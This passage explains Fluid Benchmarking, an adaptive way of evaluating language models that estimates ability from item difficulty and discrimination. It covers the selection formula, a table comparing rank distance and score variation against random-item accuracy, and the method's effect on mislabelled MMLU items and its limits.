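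Ranking models by estimated ability can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Suppose three items have discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. One model solves only the first item, and another solves only the second and third. Their accuracies are 33% and 67%. The ability estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the solved items, which is 2 for the first model and 1.5 for the second, so the first model ranks higher. Item difficulty affects this order only when the models are tested on different items.

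That is the case in Fluid Benchmarking, the method that Hofmann and colleagues propose. It chooses each item according to the model's earlier answers, by calculating how informative every remaining item would be:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the probability that the model solves the item, given the current estimate of its ability. If two items both have a discrimination of 2, one that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 25 times as much information as one it has a 99% chance of solving. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

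The researchers used results from 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks. They tested the method on checkpoints from six other models. In the table, rank distance is the gap between a model's predicted rank and its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. Variation is how much the score jumped between checkpoints, relative to its overall change during training. Lower values are better for both.

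| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Ability from random items | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, estimating ability instead of accuracy improved rank distance only slightly, and choosing the items added almost no further improvement. But choosing the items halved the variation, which helps a developer tell whether the latest checkpoint has improved. In the last 30% of one training run, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed roughly level while estimated ability kept rising.

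Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled items, averaging 0.01 compared with 0.75 in a random selection of 100 MMLU items. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, because strong models are no more likely than weak ones to give the answer marked correct.

Ability estimates depend on the model results used to fit the method. Items that none of the 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't tell them apart for a stronger model until someone refits it with newer results. If the item values are public, a developer could also gain more by training on the few most informative items than on the same number of random ones.

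Hofmann and colleagues validated the estimates by comparing predicted ranks with accuracy on similar benchmarks, which shows that the estimates carry over from one test to another. Testing whether they also predict which model people find more useful would require a comparison with readers, like the one in *Chronologic*.
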